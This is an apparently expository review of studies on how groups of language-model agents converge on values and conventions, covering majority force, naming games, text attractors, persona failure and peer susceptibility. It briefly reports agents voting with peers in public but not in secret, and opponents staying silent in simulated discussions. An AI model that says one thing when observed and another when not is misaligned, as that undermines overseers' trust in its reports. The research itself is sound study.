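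Huang and colleagues did this in a debate about a faulty phone, in which seven agents backed one remedy, three backed another, and a moderator chose between them over several rounds. The moderator initially preferred the majority's remedy in two conditions and the minority's in the other two. Across all conditions, its outputs sided with the majority about 72 per cent of the time on average, hardly more than the majority's 70 per cent share. The moderator clearly responded to the others, since it often abandoned its initial preference, but these averages give no real sign of strict conformity. They don't rule it out either, because each condition had four runs and the two sides made different arguments.

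The debates run by Batra and colleagues allow a similar check. Three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's responses and answered again. After 12 rounds, 94 to 99 per cent of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent when the copies reconsidered without seeing one another's answers. If the copies had imitated one another at random, two thirds of the groups that began split two to one and later agreed would have settled on the majority's answer. In a shorter, three-round run, 73 to 83 per cent of such groups did so, depending on the model.

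That is a small excess, and conformity need not be the cause. If two copies of a model independently reach the same answer, a third copy probably finds it plausible too, even if it ignores how many peers chose it. Peers' arguments also matter. When Batra and colleagues separated each message into its answer and its reasoning, the reasoning accounted for between 66 and 70 per cent of the influence on questions about values. Tests that show agents only a list of their peers' answer letters therefore leave out much of what influences them in a real discussion.

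*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares groups of agents with groups of people and finds that a single agent's switch to the majority answer can turn a group's loss into a gain if that answer is better, or a gain into a loss if it is worse. Its simple model of majority pressure fits agents' changes of mind better than people's, so human discussion seems to involve more than how many people hold each answer.

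### Does the response exceed the majority's share?

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) measured how agents respond to majorities of every size. Each agent in a group started with one of two opinions. The software repeatedly picked an agent, showed it a list of everyone else's current opinions and asked it to choose again. The opinions were meaningless, so an agent's only reason to prefer one was the others' choices.

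For most models, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P = ½ [1 + tanh(Fm)]

where *m* is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. If the group is split 60 to 40, *m* is 0.2. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call *F* the majority force. If *F* is zero, the agent in effect tosses a coin, and if *F* is very large, it always joins the majority. The same formula describes how atoms line up in a simple model of a magnet, and *Physics of Agents* (2026) likewise uses statistical mechanics to predict the collective behaviour of AI agents.

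Near an even split, tanh(*Fm*) is almost equal to *Fm*, so the agent's lean towards one side is about *F* times the group's lean. If 51 per cent of the group holds an opinion and *F* is 2, the agent chooses it about 52 per cent of the time. Agents are therefore conformist in the strict sense only if *F* is greater than 1. If *F* is between 0 and 1, they follow the majority, but not strongly enough to make it grow.

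| Majority force *F* | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Chance of joining an 80% majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% |
| 2 | 69% | 92% |
| 3.5 | 80% | 99% |

A force slightly above 1 isn't enough to make everyone agree. With an *F* of 1.2, agents join the majority more often than its share would predict until it reaches about 83 per cent, and less often above that, so the group stays near that level. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group reaches full agreement quickly only if *F* exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of its size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

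In groups of 50, agents running on the stronger models, GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, reached complete agreement in all 20 simulations. Agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did, and those on GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned slightly against small majorities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed well above the threshold for full agreement in groups of 1,000. Newer models have superseded every model in the study, so the 2024 finding that stronger models conformed more doesn't show how much today's models would conform.

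Some people respond about as strongly as the middle of this range. The conformist students in the experiment by Efferson and colleagues followed majorities of 60 and 80 per cent at rates that correspond to an *F* of between about 1.7 and 2.7. The strongest conformity possible in Henrich and Boyd's version of the formal theory, in which a learner sees three people, is weaker. At an even split, it is only as steep as an *F* of 1.5. An agent that reads the whole list can react to a tiny majority that a learner who sees three people would usually miss.

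For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew. Llama 3 70B could coordinate reliably only in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4o only in groups of up to about 80. De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the roughly 200 relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is loose, because maintaining a relationship is very different from reading a list of opinions.

The limits may come from poor counting rather than social behavior. A model that can't accurately count a long list of opinions will respond weakly to the majority. De Marzo and colleagues tested this with simple counting tasks and found no major difference between models or list lengths. But Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, re-tested the game with six models and attributed the critical group size to how agents count a list of opinions rather than to how opinions spread.

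The strict result also depends on the opinions having no content. People conform most strongly when they know little, and these agents had no information. The evidence is less clear for agents that already have a view. According to Bito and colleagues, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gradually raised the share of peers who disagreed with an agent and found that its chance of switching rose in an S-shape, with thresholds that differed widely between models. An agent with a threshold of 80 per cent disagreement will give in to only the largest majorities, so it would slow the spread of a new value until nearly everyone else had adopted it.

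### What agents say when others can see

A person may go along with a group because she thinks its members know something, or because she wants to avoid trouble. Psychologists call these informational and normative conformity. Someone who agrees only to avoid trouble has not adopted the group's values and may say something else in private.

Bito and colleagues tested this by telling an agent that its vote for a fruit was either public, with its name attached, or secret. The rest of the prompt was identical. Every peer whose opinion the agent had heard preferred the other fruit. They collected 120 votes for each combination of condition and number of peers. With four peers, four of the six models voted with their peers more often when the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B did not.

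However, GPT-5.1 conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. Most models also conformed more if they would keep working with the same people. All but Llama 3.1 8B conformed more when their peers had seen the room and knew its lighting, which is a good reason to trust those peers. People also conform more when they are observed, evaluated or expect future contact. All six models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have superseded them.

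A model that votes with its peers in public but against them in secret has complied without adopting their view, so the conformity that disappears in the secret ballot can't be value convergence. The conformity that remains might be, but the agent's original preference was only a preference about fruit, given in a line of its prompt. The agent lost nothing by giving it up, and many people would also go along with their colleagues on such a minor choice.

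YS looked for the same gap in whole groups. Sometimes most people in a group privately reject a norm but keep it up because each believes that the others support it. This is called pluralistic ignorance. Students in a 1993 study by Prentice and Miller, for example, overestimated how comfortable their peers were with campus drinking. In the simulated discussions, 80 per cent of the agents privately opposed the policy. YS confirmed this by asking each agent for its honest view before the discussion began, then counted how many opponents objected in public.

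| Model | Opponents who did not object in public | The same, with neutral instructions | Discussions that turned after a dissenter spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
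| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

The original instructions told opponents that others seemed to support the policy and that they should try to fit in, so an agent that obeyed would conform even if it had no tendency to do so otherwise. YS therefore removed both instructions, and the third column shows the results. With every model, at least half of the opponents still failed to object, and YS concludes that conformity arises from the discussion itself. But removing those instructions would have left in the description of who backed the policy. In the published example, that description includes a warning that opposing a ban on petrol leaf blowers could look anti-environment, which is a fairly strong hint to keep quiet.

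The study used a simple keyword count to identify who had objected, and it counted neutral remarks as conformity, just like praise for the policy. This doesn't seem to have inflated the figures, at least for GPT-4o mini, since human readers of 100 of its discussions judged more of the opponents to have conformed than the keyword count indicated. But an agent can stay vague in a meeting without adopting the group's values.

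The last column shows how often a discussion turned, meaning that open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points, after one speaker admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. Only GPT-4o's discussions turned at all often. The admission turned 48 per cent of them, while telling the group that an anonymous poll had found 80 per cent opposition turned 25 per cent. By contrast, research that YS cites found that people changed their behaviour quickly once they learned what others really thought. YS infers that simulated norms are more stable than human ones. However, the study had no matching human groups, and the famous human cases are a biased sample because a lone dissenter whom everybody ignored is rarely recorded.

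The discussions did change what agents believed about one another. When YS asked opponents afterwards how much of the group privately opposed the policy, GPT-4o mini agents estimated 66 per cent on average, GPT-4o agents 49 per cent and Kimi agents 42 per cent, all well below the true 80 per cent. But YS did not ask the opponents for their own views again, so its results don't show whether they had adopted the view they had failed to challenge or were only keeping quiet.

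An agent's stated reasons for changing its answer are a poor substitute for asking it again in private. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers after reading their peers' responses, and made them answer before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65 per cent of these agents already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 22 per cent of agents that changed their answers without seeing any peers. Much of the reasoning came after the change, so it could not have caused it. When a selfish follower in the Valley Tribe wrote that it strongly agreed with Yuri's philosophy, it may likewise have been explaining a change that had already happened as it read about him.

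## Did the agents converge by copying, or because they are the same model?

The seven followers in the Valley Tribe were all GPT-4o, with slightly different instructions. If they all end up praising cooperation, they may have learned it from Yuri or from one another, but each may also have given the answer that GPT-4o tends to give anyone. When human villagers who used to disagree come to agree, one has probably influenced another, because they didn't start out so alike.

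Anthropologists have faced a similar problem since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs across many societies. Francis Galton objected that some of these societies might share a custom because they had inherited it from common ancestors or borrowed it from neighbours, not because each had found that it worked. If ten villages inherited their bride price from one founding village, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Anthropologists later assembled a sample of 186 cultures with as few such connections as possible.

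Agents that share weights are more closely related than any two villages, so adding ten more GPT-4o followers to a simulation gives a researcher more measurements of one model but little evidence about whether a different model would do the same. Galton worried that researchers could mistake the effects of common descent or copying for independent adaptation. Here, researchers hope to detect copying, and they can mistake the effects of common descent for it.

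The experiments on success showed signs that agents behaved alike because they shared a model or model family. Fishing villages developed norms that clustered by model family, and nearly all the hill-searching agents started at the exact centre of the grid. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour that emerges from interaction is hard to distinguish from behaviour that models retrieve from their training.

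### How agents agree on a meaningless name

Choices with no right answer make the problem easier to study. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. The software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent then saw its partner's choice and remembered its last five games. The instructions didn't mention a wider group, and the software shuffled the list of letters every time. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models, which newer models have since superseded.

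Groups agreed on a single letter with all four models, and within 15 rounds with all but the oldest, Llama 2. A simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how. With Llama 3.1, agents that matched their partner in their first game used the same letter again 99.4 per cent of the time, and those that did not match switched 97.3 per cent of the time. Pairs therefore agree quickly, but then meet agents that have agreed on the other letter. Eventually one letter becomes more common, so agents meet it more often and adopt it until the whole group uses it.

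Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because most agents picked it before interacting with any others. An observer who saw only the end of the game would see perfect agreement but could not tell that most agents had agreed from the start.

A more surprising bias appeared when the first choices were balanced. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By their third game they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, and that small preference was enough to shift the whole group towards M. The preference came from how the model responded to its history. After playing M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, an agent chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent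 would choose Q 84.8 per cent of the time, but the model chose it only 45.1 per cent of the time.

Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that can arise among individually unbiased agents. That is right if "unbiased" describes an agent's first choice. But a single agent would show the same asymmetry if a researcher typed those two histories into its context, so the uneven response comes from the model, even though the group creates the histories. To learn a model's prior, a researcher therefore has to test it both with no memory and with the kinds of memory that agents will build up.

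### How many stubborn agents overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed on one of the two letters, Ashery and colleagues introduced committed agents that always used the other. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a convention. With language model agents, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent.

The number of committed agents needed to change a group's letter depended on the model and on which letter the group already used. Each model had a stronger letter, the one its groups usually settled on when they started afresh, and replacing it took more committed agents than replacing the weaker one. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it even without committed agents.

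Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar test in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using nine small open-weight models and committed minorities of 10 to 40 per cent. For two of the models, a minority of 20 per cent was enough to overturn the convention in at least half of the runs. Two more needed 30 per cent and three needed 40. For the last two, no minority tested was enough.

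Yuri, who never changes his behaviour in the first game, is in effect a committed minority of one. The naming games suggest that one such agent can be enough to move a group towards something the model already favours, but that far more are needed to move it the other way. If GPT-4o leans towards cooperation, Yuri was pushing the group in the easier direction.

### Larger groups make the outcome more predictable

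In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "her" and "his". They used GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1. Running thousands of agents directly would have been too expensive, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 memories an agent could have, and simulated the groups from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched smaller groups in which the models made the choices directly.

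Groups of three GPT-4o agents choosing between the words "White" and "African" settled on "African" 59.9 per cent of the time. This rose to 72.0 per cent for groups of ten and 98.1 per cent for groups of 100, and groups of 1,000 practically always chose it. A few early coincidences can determine which word a small group settles on, but in a large group they cancel out, and a slight bias in how the model responds to its history has time to take effect.

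For very large groups, Flint and colleagues describe the process with the equation

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The first term subtracts the agents that leave state *k*, and the second adds those that arrive. The equation has no random term, so a group that starts with empty memories can end in only one way. Every P comes from the model's responses to the prompt, so anyone who knows these responses can calculate the winning word before the agents meet.

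The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups sometimes converged on a word that agents did not prefer at first. A lone Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", agents on all four models had nearly identical first preferences, yet QwQ-32B and Phi-4 groups converged on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

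Prestige theory instead predicts that separate groups that begin alike will often settle on different variants. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that above the critical size a shared word no longer counts as a norm, because repeated runs under the same conditions can't produce a different one. It calls the result "social scaffolding". The agents still need contact to agree, and they do copy words from their partners, but copying doesn't affect which word a large group settles on. Researchers can check for this by running a simulation many times from the same start. If every run ends with the same values, the model or the prompt probably determined them.

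### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offer a simpler explanation for the first naming-game results. Models' training data includes papers about coordination games, so the agents may have recognised the game and reproduced its known outcome. When Barrie and Törnberg showed a model the instructions, it identified the game as a coordination game, recommended repeating any choice that had succeeded, and predicted rapid convergence. They also object that agents that keep the last matching word are almost guaranteed to converge.

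Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, the researchers behind the game, answered in June 2025 in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They point out that the literature gives no indication of which letter should win. They also asked several models whether they were playing against one partner or a whole population, and the models always answered one partner. An agent that believed this and rigidly followed the advice to repeat a success would keep using the first letter that worked, which would keep the group divided. Finally, they argue that agents reproducing an outcome they already knew would not abandon an established convention when a few others used a different letter.

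These are good arguments against recitation, but they don't rule out the shared model as an explanation. The reply also cites the Llama 3.1 groups that dropped the weaker letter unprompted. That is evidence against a memorised script, but it is also the clearest case of a group following its model's bias.

Bin Tareaf found that identical agents can also appear to negotiate when they see their options in the same order. In the first version of that study's naming game, every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and groups agreed very quickly. When each agent had its own shuffled list, seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long. Some of the original speed therefore came from the shared order. Even with shuffled lists, groups agreed at least twice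 as fast as in a classical simulation of the game, which Bin Tareaf attributes to a shared preference for certain names. Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

### Texts that become alike with nobody to imitate

Cultural attraction theory, which goes back to the anthropologist Dan Sperber's work in the 1980s, offers an alternative to copying as an explanation of why people agree. It holds that people reconstruct what they hear, often in similar ways. After enough retellings, stories that began differently can end up alike, whether or not the people telling them were successful, admired or in the majority.

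In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested this by passing texts along chains of 50 agents. Each agent received only the previous agent's text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They used 20 starting texts and six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, all since superseded. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

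For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final = I + s × initial

If the slope *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves every text towards an attractor at *I*/(1 − *s*). The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*. It equals 1 when the line is flat, which means that the starting text has no effect on where the chain ends. Suppose positivity is scored from −1 to 1, *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2. The attractor is then at 0.5. A chain that starts with a gloomy text at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and one that starts with a cheerful text at 0.9 ends at 0.58. The gap between the chains shrinks from 1.4 to 0.28, although no text passed between them.

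One chain began with an angry message that called its recipient an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 GPT-3.5 agents had each continued the text, it had become an affectionate tribute to a friend who had died. When the agents only had to rephrase the message, it stayed hostile but became more polite. Perez and colleagues found that freer tasks generally produced stronger attraction. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and in most cases quickly fell to nearly zero.

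For some properties, the position of the attractor varied between models, and a model could have more than one. With the two Llama models, positivity scores clustered around two separate peaks. Selective copying would have more influence in that case than with a single attractor, as Henrich and Boyd argued about people.

An agent that reflects on its day and saves the result is also rewriting a text, under a fairly open-ended instruction. Thirty evenings of reflection could therefore act like a chain of thirty rewrites. If the model tends to make each version a little kinder, a selfish agent could become kinder with no other agents to copy. Vallinder and Hughes suspected something similar when new Claude agents wrote strategies more generous than the ones they had read.

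### Agents that never held their assigned values

The agents may also never have taken on the different values they were assigned. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (September 2026) measured this failure in about 1,200 agents, using two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasise security, to self-expression values. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each agent expressed.

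| Model | Did not express assigned values, strict scoring | The same, lenient scoring | Drifted later, strict scoring | Final share with traditional and survival values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 47.5% | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 52.5% | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67.9% | 62.9% | 6.4% | 39.2% |

Strict scoring required an agent to lean clearly in its assigned direction, while lenient scoring also accepted a balanced position. The first two columns cover an agent's first two conversations, before it had much memory of anyone else.

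The researchers assigned traditional and survival values to only 10.3 per cent of agents. By the end, the share with those values had more than tripled with Gemini and Gemma. The share with balanced values on both scales fell with every model, from 19.8 per cent to between 6.6 and 13.0 per cent. Comparing the assigned profiles with the final ones would exaggerate how much the agents influenced one another, because more than half didn't express their assigned values at the outset and very few changed later. Several rare combinations of values also became more common, so the agents didn't all end up with the same values.

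The drift figures are probably somewhat too low, because the study compared an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which included those two and averaged only about six conversations. The judge's ratings are also approximate, by the study's own account. Even so, the gap between early failure and later drift is too large for these problems to explain.

The instructions caused part of the failure. In a smaller test of 82 agents, the researchers removed details such as age, religion and occupation, leaving only the values. Under strict scoring, the share of GPT-4o agents that expressed their assigned values rose from 44 to 71 per cent, but Gemma's rose only from 32 to 39 per cent. The comparison is rough because the smaller test had a more even mix of profiles. Telling agents to be persuasive also made them much less likely to express their assigned values, perhaps because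 it prompts a general style of argument that crowds out the persona.

In the Valley Tribe, a failure like this could produce a gradual rise that looks like learning. A selfish follower's stored score is −0.7 on the first morning whether or not GPT-4o plays the part convincingly. If the model then proposes changes toward its own prior, the score will move there over several days.

But neither this nor attraction can explain all of the results. Selfish followers hardly changed when Yuri's cooperation failed, although they ran on the same model and reflected every evening. Both explanations fit the prosocial followers better, since their scores rose nearly as much when he failed as when he succeeded.

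### What happens when the models differ

If agents running on different models still come to agree, shared weights can't be the reason. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 agents played a naming game with meaningless five-letter labels. Half the agents ran on a larger model and half on a smaller one from the same family. Each agent began with a memory full of one label, and the two halves had different labels. The agents were not offered a reward or instructed to agree.

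The groups converged, usually on the larger model's label. They settled on it 67 per cent of the time with GPT-5 and Gemma 4 models, 81 per cent with Claude and 83 per cent with Qwen 3.5, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers supplied the labels, so neither model had any reason to prefer one before the game, which makes the result good evidence that agents copy one another.

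The larger models had more influence because they were slower to give up their own labels. Minegishi and colleagues estimated how strongly each model repeats the most common label in its memory, and got 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52 for the three sizes of Gemma 4. A model with a high value repeats the majority label at a rate higher than that label's share of its memory, which is conformity in the strict sense. But because the model's memory starts out full of its own label, this conformity at first makes it keep that label rather than adopt another model's. In groups of three similar-sized models from different families, the models' labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the time, so no model clearly dominated.

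Conversations about real issues show a similar imbalance. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, sometimes with a copy of themselves and sometimes with another model. Each model's conversations with itself settled into a characteristic pattern. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Agents in a mixed group might therefore follow an exemplar because of the model it runs on, regardless of how successful it is.

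### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A researcher could test these explanations by running the Valley Tribe with four changes. Before the agents meet, she would measure their values, both with an empty memory and with sample histories, to find out which values the model tends toward and which agents have taken on their assigned values.

In the first condition, the agents have no contact. They live through the same events and reflect every evening, but read neutral news instead of reports of the same length about one another. Liao and colleagues' runs without an exemplar are not a substitute for this condition, because the followers could still influence each other. Batra and colleagues studied debates with a better comparison, in which the copies reconsidered their answers alone.

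The second condition reverses the exemplar's values but keeps his success the same, so followers see a rich miser. He should live in a neighbouring valley that they only read about. If he lived in theirs, his robberies would change which behaviour is profitable there, and they could learn from that without copying him.

The third condition mixes agents from several model families. Each family should serve as the exemplar in some runs. Otherwise, a model that rarely changes its values could be mistaken for one that the other agents copy.

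In the fourth, the exemplar succeeds with values that oppose the measured prior. This differs from the miser because a reversed exemplar opposes the prior only if the original agreed with it. The researcher could choose a value on which two models lean in opposite directions, as GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups do with "her" and "his", so that the same exemplar agrees with one model's prior and opposes the other's.

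| Condition | If agents copy success | If the shared model draws them together | If they never held their assigned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | They stay different | They still grow alike over time | They are alike at the first measurement and stay so |
| Rich miser | They become more selfish | They end up where they did with a generous exemplar | They show the same values as with a generous exemplar, from the start |
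| Mixed model families | All families approach the exemplar | Each family gathers around its own values | Each family shows its own values from the start |
| Exemplar opposes the prior | They move towards him and away from the prior | They move towards the prior and away from him | They stay near the prior throughout |

The results would probably fall somewhere between the columns, because copying and a shared prior can act together. Suppose that each day a follower's score moves a fraction *a* of the way to the exemplar's score *e* and a fraction *b* of the way to the model's own position *m*. It will settle at

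(a·e + b·m) / (a + b)

Testing followers with a generous exemplar at +3.6 and with a miser at −3.6 gives two equations, which are enough to find both *m*, the model's own position, and the exemplar's share of the influence, a/(a + b). Suppose followers end at +1.5 with the generous exemplar and +0.5 with the miser. These results differ by 1.0 and the exemplars by 7.2, so the exemplar's share is 1.0/7.2, or about 14 per cent, and *m* is about +1.2. A researcher who ran only the generous version would see followers rise from −0.7 to +1.5 and might attribute the whole rise to the exemplar, even though followers would also have risen to +0.5 with the miser.

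## What can an agent with fixed weights keep of what it copied?

A girl who learns generosity from a hunter stays generous after he moves to another village. Reading about him doesn't change a language model agent's weights, so the agent can keep only the text that its software puts back into its context. The net change in its values depends on how strongly it responds to what it is reading and on what the software saves.

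### How strongly agents respond to their peers' values

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured this response for 56 values from a survey by Schwartz, such as equality and wealth. For each value they prepared ten yes-or-no questions, such as "Should everyone have the same opportunities in society?" An agent read five peers' answers before giving its own, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorsed the value. The researchers raised or lowered the peers' average score by telling some of them to take an extreme position, always against the agent's usual leaning.

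They then fitted a straight line for each value:

y = βx + c

Here *x* is the average score of the answers the agent read, *y* is the score of its own answer, and *c* is a constant. The slope β is the agent's susceptibility. An agent with a β of 0 ignores its peers, and one with a β of 1 moves one point for every point their average moves. Averaged over the 56 values, β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. Newer models have superseded all five in the study.

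Susceptibility varied even more between values than between models. With Qwen3-8B, β was 1.05 for preserving one's public image and 0.99 for detachment from worldly concerns, but averaged only 0.45 for values concerning other people's welfare. If other models show the same pattern, sharing and kindness are among the harder values for an exemplar to shift. However, models probably endorse these values already, in which case the 0.45 mainly measures resistance to being pushed away from them.

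The peers had no wealth, fame or following, so β measures how far an agent moves towards whatever it reads. An admired exemplar might move it further. The prompt also told agents to examine the other answers and then update their own, which probably raised β. Some of the movement had nothing to do with values. When the peers sounded confident but took no position on the value, the agent's score still moved about a third as much as it did with value-laden answers.

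The straight line fits most values well, but not all. For GPT-4o it accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in scores on average, but less than 1 per cent for the value self-respect. When Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement with new questions, the ranking of the values was only moderately similar to the first. The averages for each model are therefore more reliable than the figure for any one value.

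### What follows for agents without memory

The calculation that follows is an illustration, not one of the study's results. Suppose a village consists of identical agents with no memory, and each day every agent reads the others' latest answers and gives a new one. The average score then changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = βxₜ + c

If β is less than 1, the village settles at

m = c / (1 − β)

just as a chain of rewritten texts settles at its attractor. This score depends only on the model and the prompt, so it is the model prior as it appears in a group. With a β of 0.41 and a *c* of 2.95, *m* is 5. If a generous stranger visits and lifts the average to 9 for one day, the average over the next three days is 6.6, 5.7 and 5.3. Each day the remaining effect shrinks to β times what it was, so after three days about 7 per cent is left.

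An exemplar who stays has a lasting effect. Suppose he always scores *e* and his words make up a share *w* of what each agent reads. The equation becomes

xₜ₊₁ = β[(1 − w)xₜ + we] + c

and the village settles part of the way from *m* to *e*. The share of the gap that it closes is

βw / (1 − β + βw)

With a β of 0.41 and half of the agents' reading coming from the exemplar, the share is 26 per cent. If they read nothing else, it rises to 41 per cent, because it can never exceed β. A villager who watched an admired hunter every day for years could come to agree with him completely, but these agents would stop at the same point whether the exemplar stayed for a month or a decade.

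| Model | Mean β | Effect left three rounds after a single push | Gap closed by a permanent exemplar who supplies half the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 22% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 18% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 9% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 7% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 | 3% | 19% |

The exemplar also doesn't make the agents more alike. Suppose the agents have the same β and read the same texts, but their instructions differ, so each has its own constant *c*. The exemplar then shifts all their answers towards his by the same amount, so two agents whose constants differ by one point will always give answers one point apart.

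These results hold only when β is below 1. The estimate for public image is 1.05, though its margin of error runs from 0.73 to 1.44. If β really is 1.05, a small push grows each round until the scores reach the end of the scale. For detachment, where β is 0.99, half of a push would remain after about 69 rounds.

Liu and colleagues ran a test similar to this imaginary village. Five agents answered, five more read their answers and gave their own, and so on through several layers. The researchers intervened only on the first layer. The effect soon faded for a value with a β of 0.28 but persisted for one with a β of 0.98, as the equation predicts.

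But the effect hardly faded when the agents worked on a shared document. One Qwen3-8B agent planned an opinion piece, a second drafted it and a third revised it. The researchers told only the planner to value detachment. On a scale from 1 to 7, the plan and the draft both scored 7.0 for detachment and the finished piece scored 6.9. All three scored 3.0 when the planner had no such instruction. The drafter's and reviser's job was to preserve what they received, so the document served as a memory. The decay in the table therefore applies to agents that answer afresh each time, which many working agents don't do.

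### Anchored to a shared prior, not to a personal past

People also resist influence without ignoring it, and sociologists describe this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model of opinions. In it, person *i*'s opinion changes according to

xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ × (average opinion of the people *i* listens to) + (1 − sᵢ) × xᵢ(0)

where *sᵢ* is the person's openness to influence, from 0 to 1, and *xᵢ*(0) is the opinion they held at the start. Someone with an openness of 0 never changes, like the permanent exemplar. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the long-run result for a connected group in which everyone is at least slightly stubborn: each person's final opinion is a weighted average of the opinions that the members began with.

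The equation for agents without memory has the same form, with β as the openness and the model prior *m* in place of the person's starting opinion. Villagers are each pulled toward their own starting opinion, so they usually continue to disagree somewhat, and their final beliefs depend on where they began. Agents that run on one model are instead all pulled toward *m*, whatever their starting opinions.

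Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested whether agents are better described as anchored to their own starting opinions or to an opinion common to all agents on the same model and topic. Thirty agents argued about climate change, vaccines or gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, models that have all since been superseded. The researchers fitted an equation that included both anchors. An agent's own starting opinion never had a weight above 0.04, although the prompts kept reminding agents of it. The common opinion had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37, and including one cut the error in predicting the group's average by up to 88 per cent.

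The fitted weights also imply that an agent's neighbours had between 1 and 49 per cent of the long-run influence on its opinion, depending on the model and the topic. This share leaves out the weight on the agent's current opinion, which affects only the speed of change. Probine and colleagues caution that the common opinion may partly reflect the prompts or how they measured opinions, and not only the model's training. Their study also concerns opinions on public issues, which may change more or less easily than values.

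*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found agents that were much more open to one another. It fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to groups of five and estimated an average openness of 0.82 for GPT-4o mini and 0.98 for Mistral Large. But the Friedkin-Johnsen model has no term for an opinion that all the agents share, so the two studies are hard to compare.

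### When the software writes the value down

Suppose the software saves each agent's current value to a file every evening and restores it every morning, much like the daily belief updates in the Valley Tribe. If a day of reading about the exemplar moves the saved value 5 per cent of the remaining distance towards the exemplar's, it will have moved about half of the way after two weeks and 95 per cent after two months. Because each day starts from the value saved the evening before, even a weak influence can eventually lead to full convergence.

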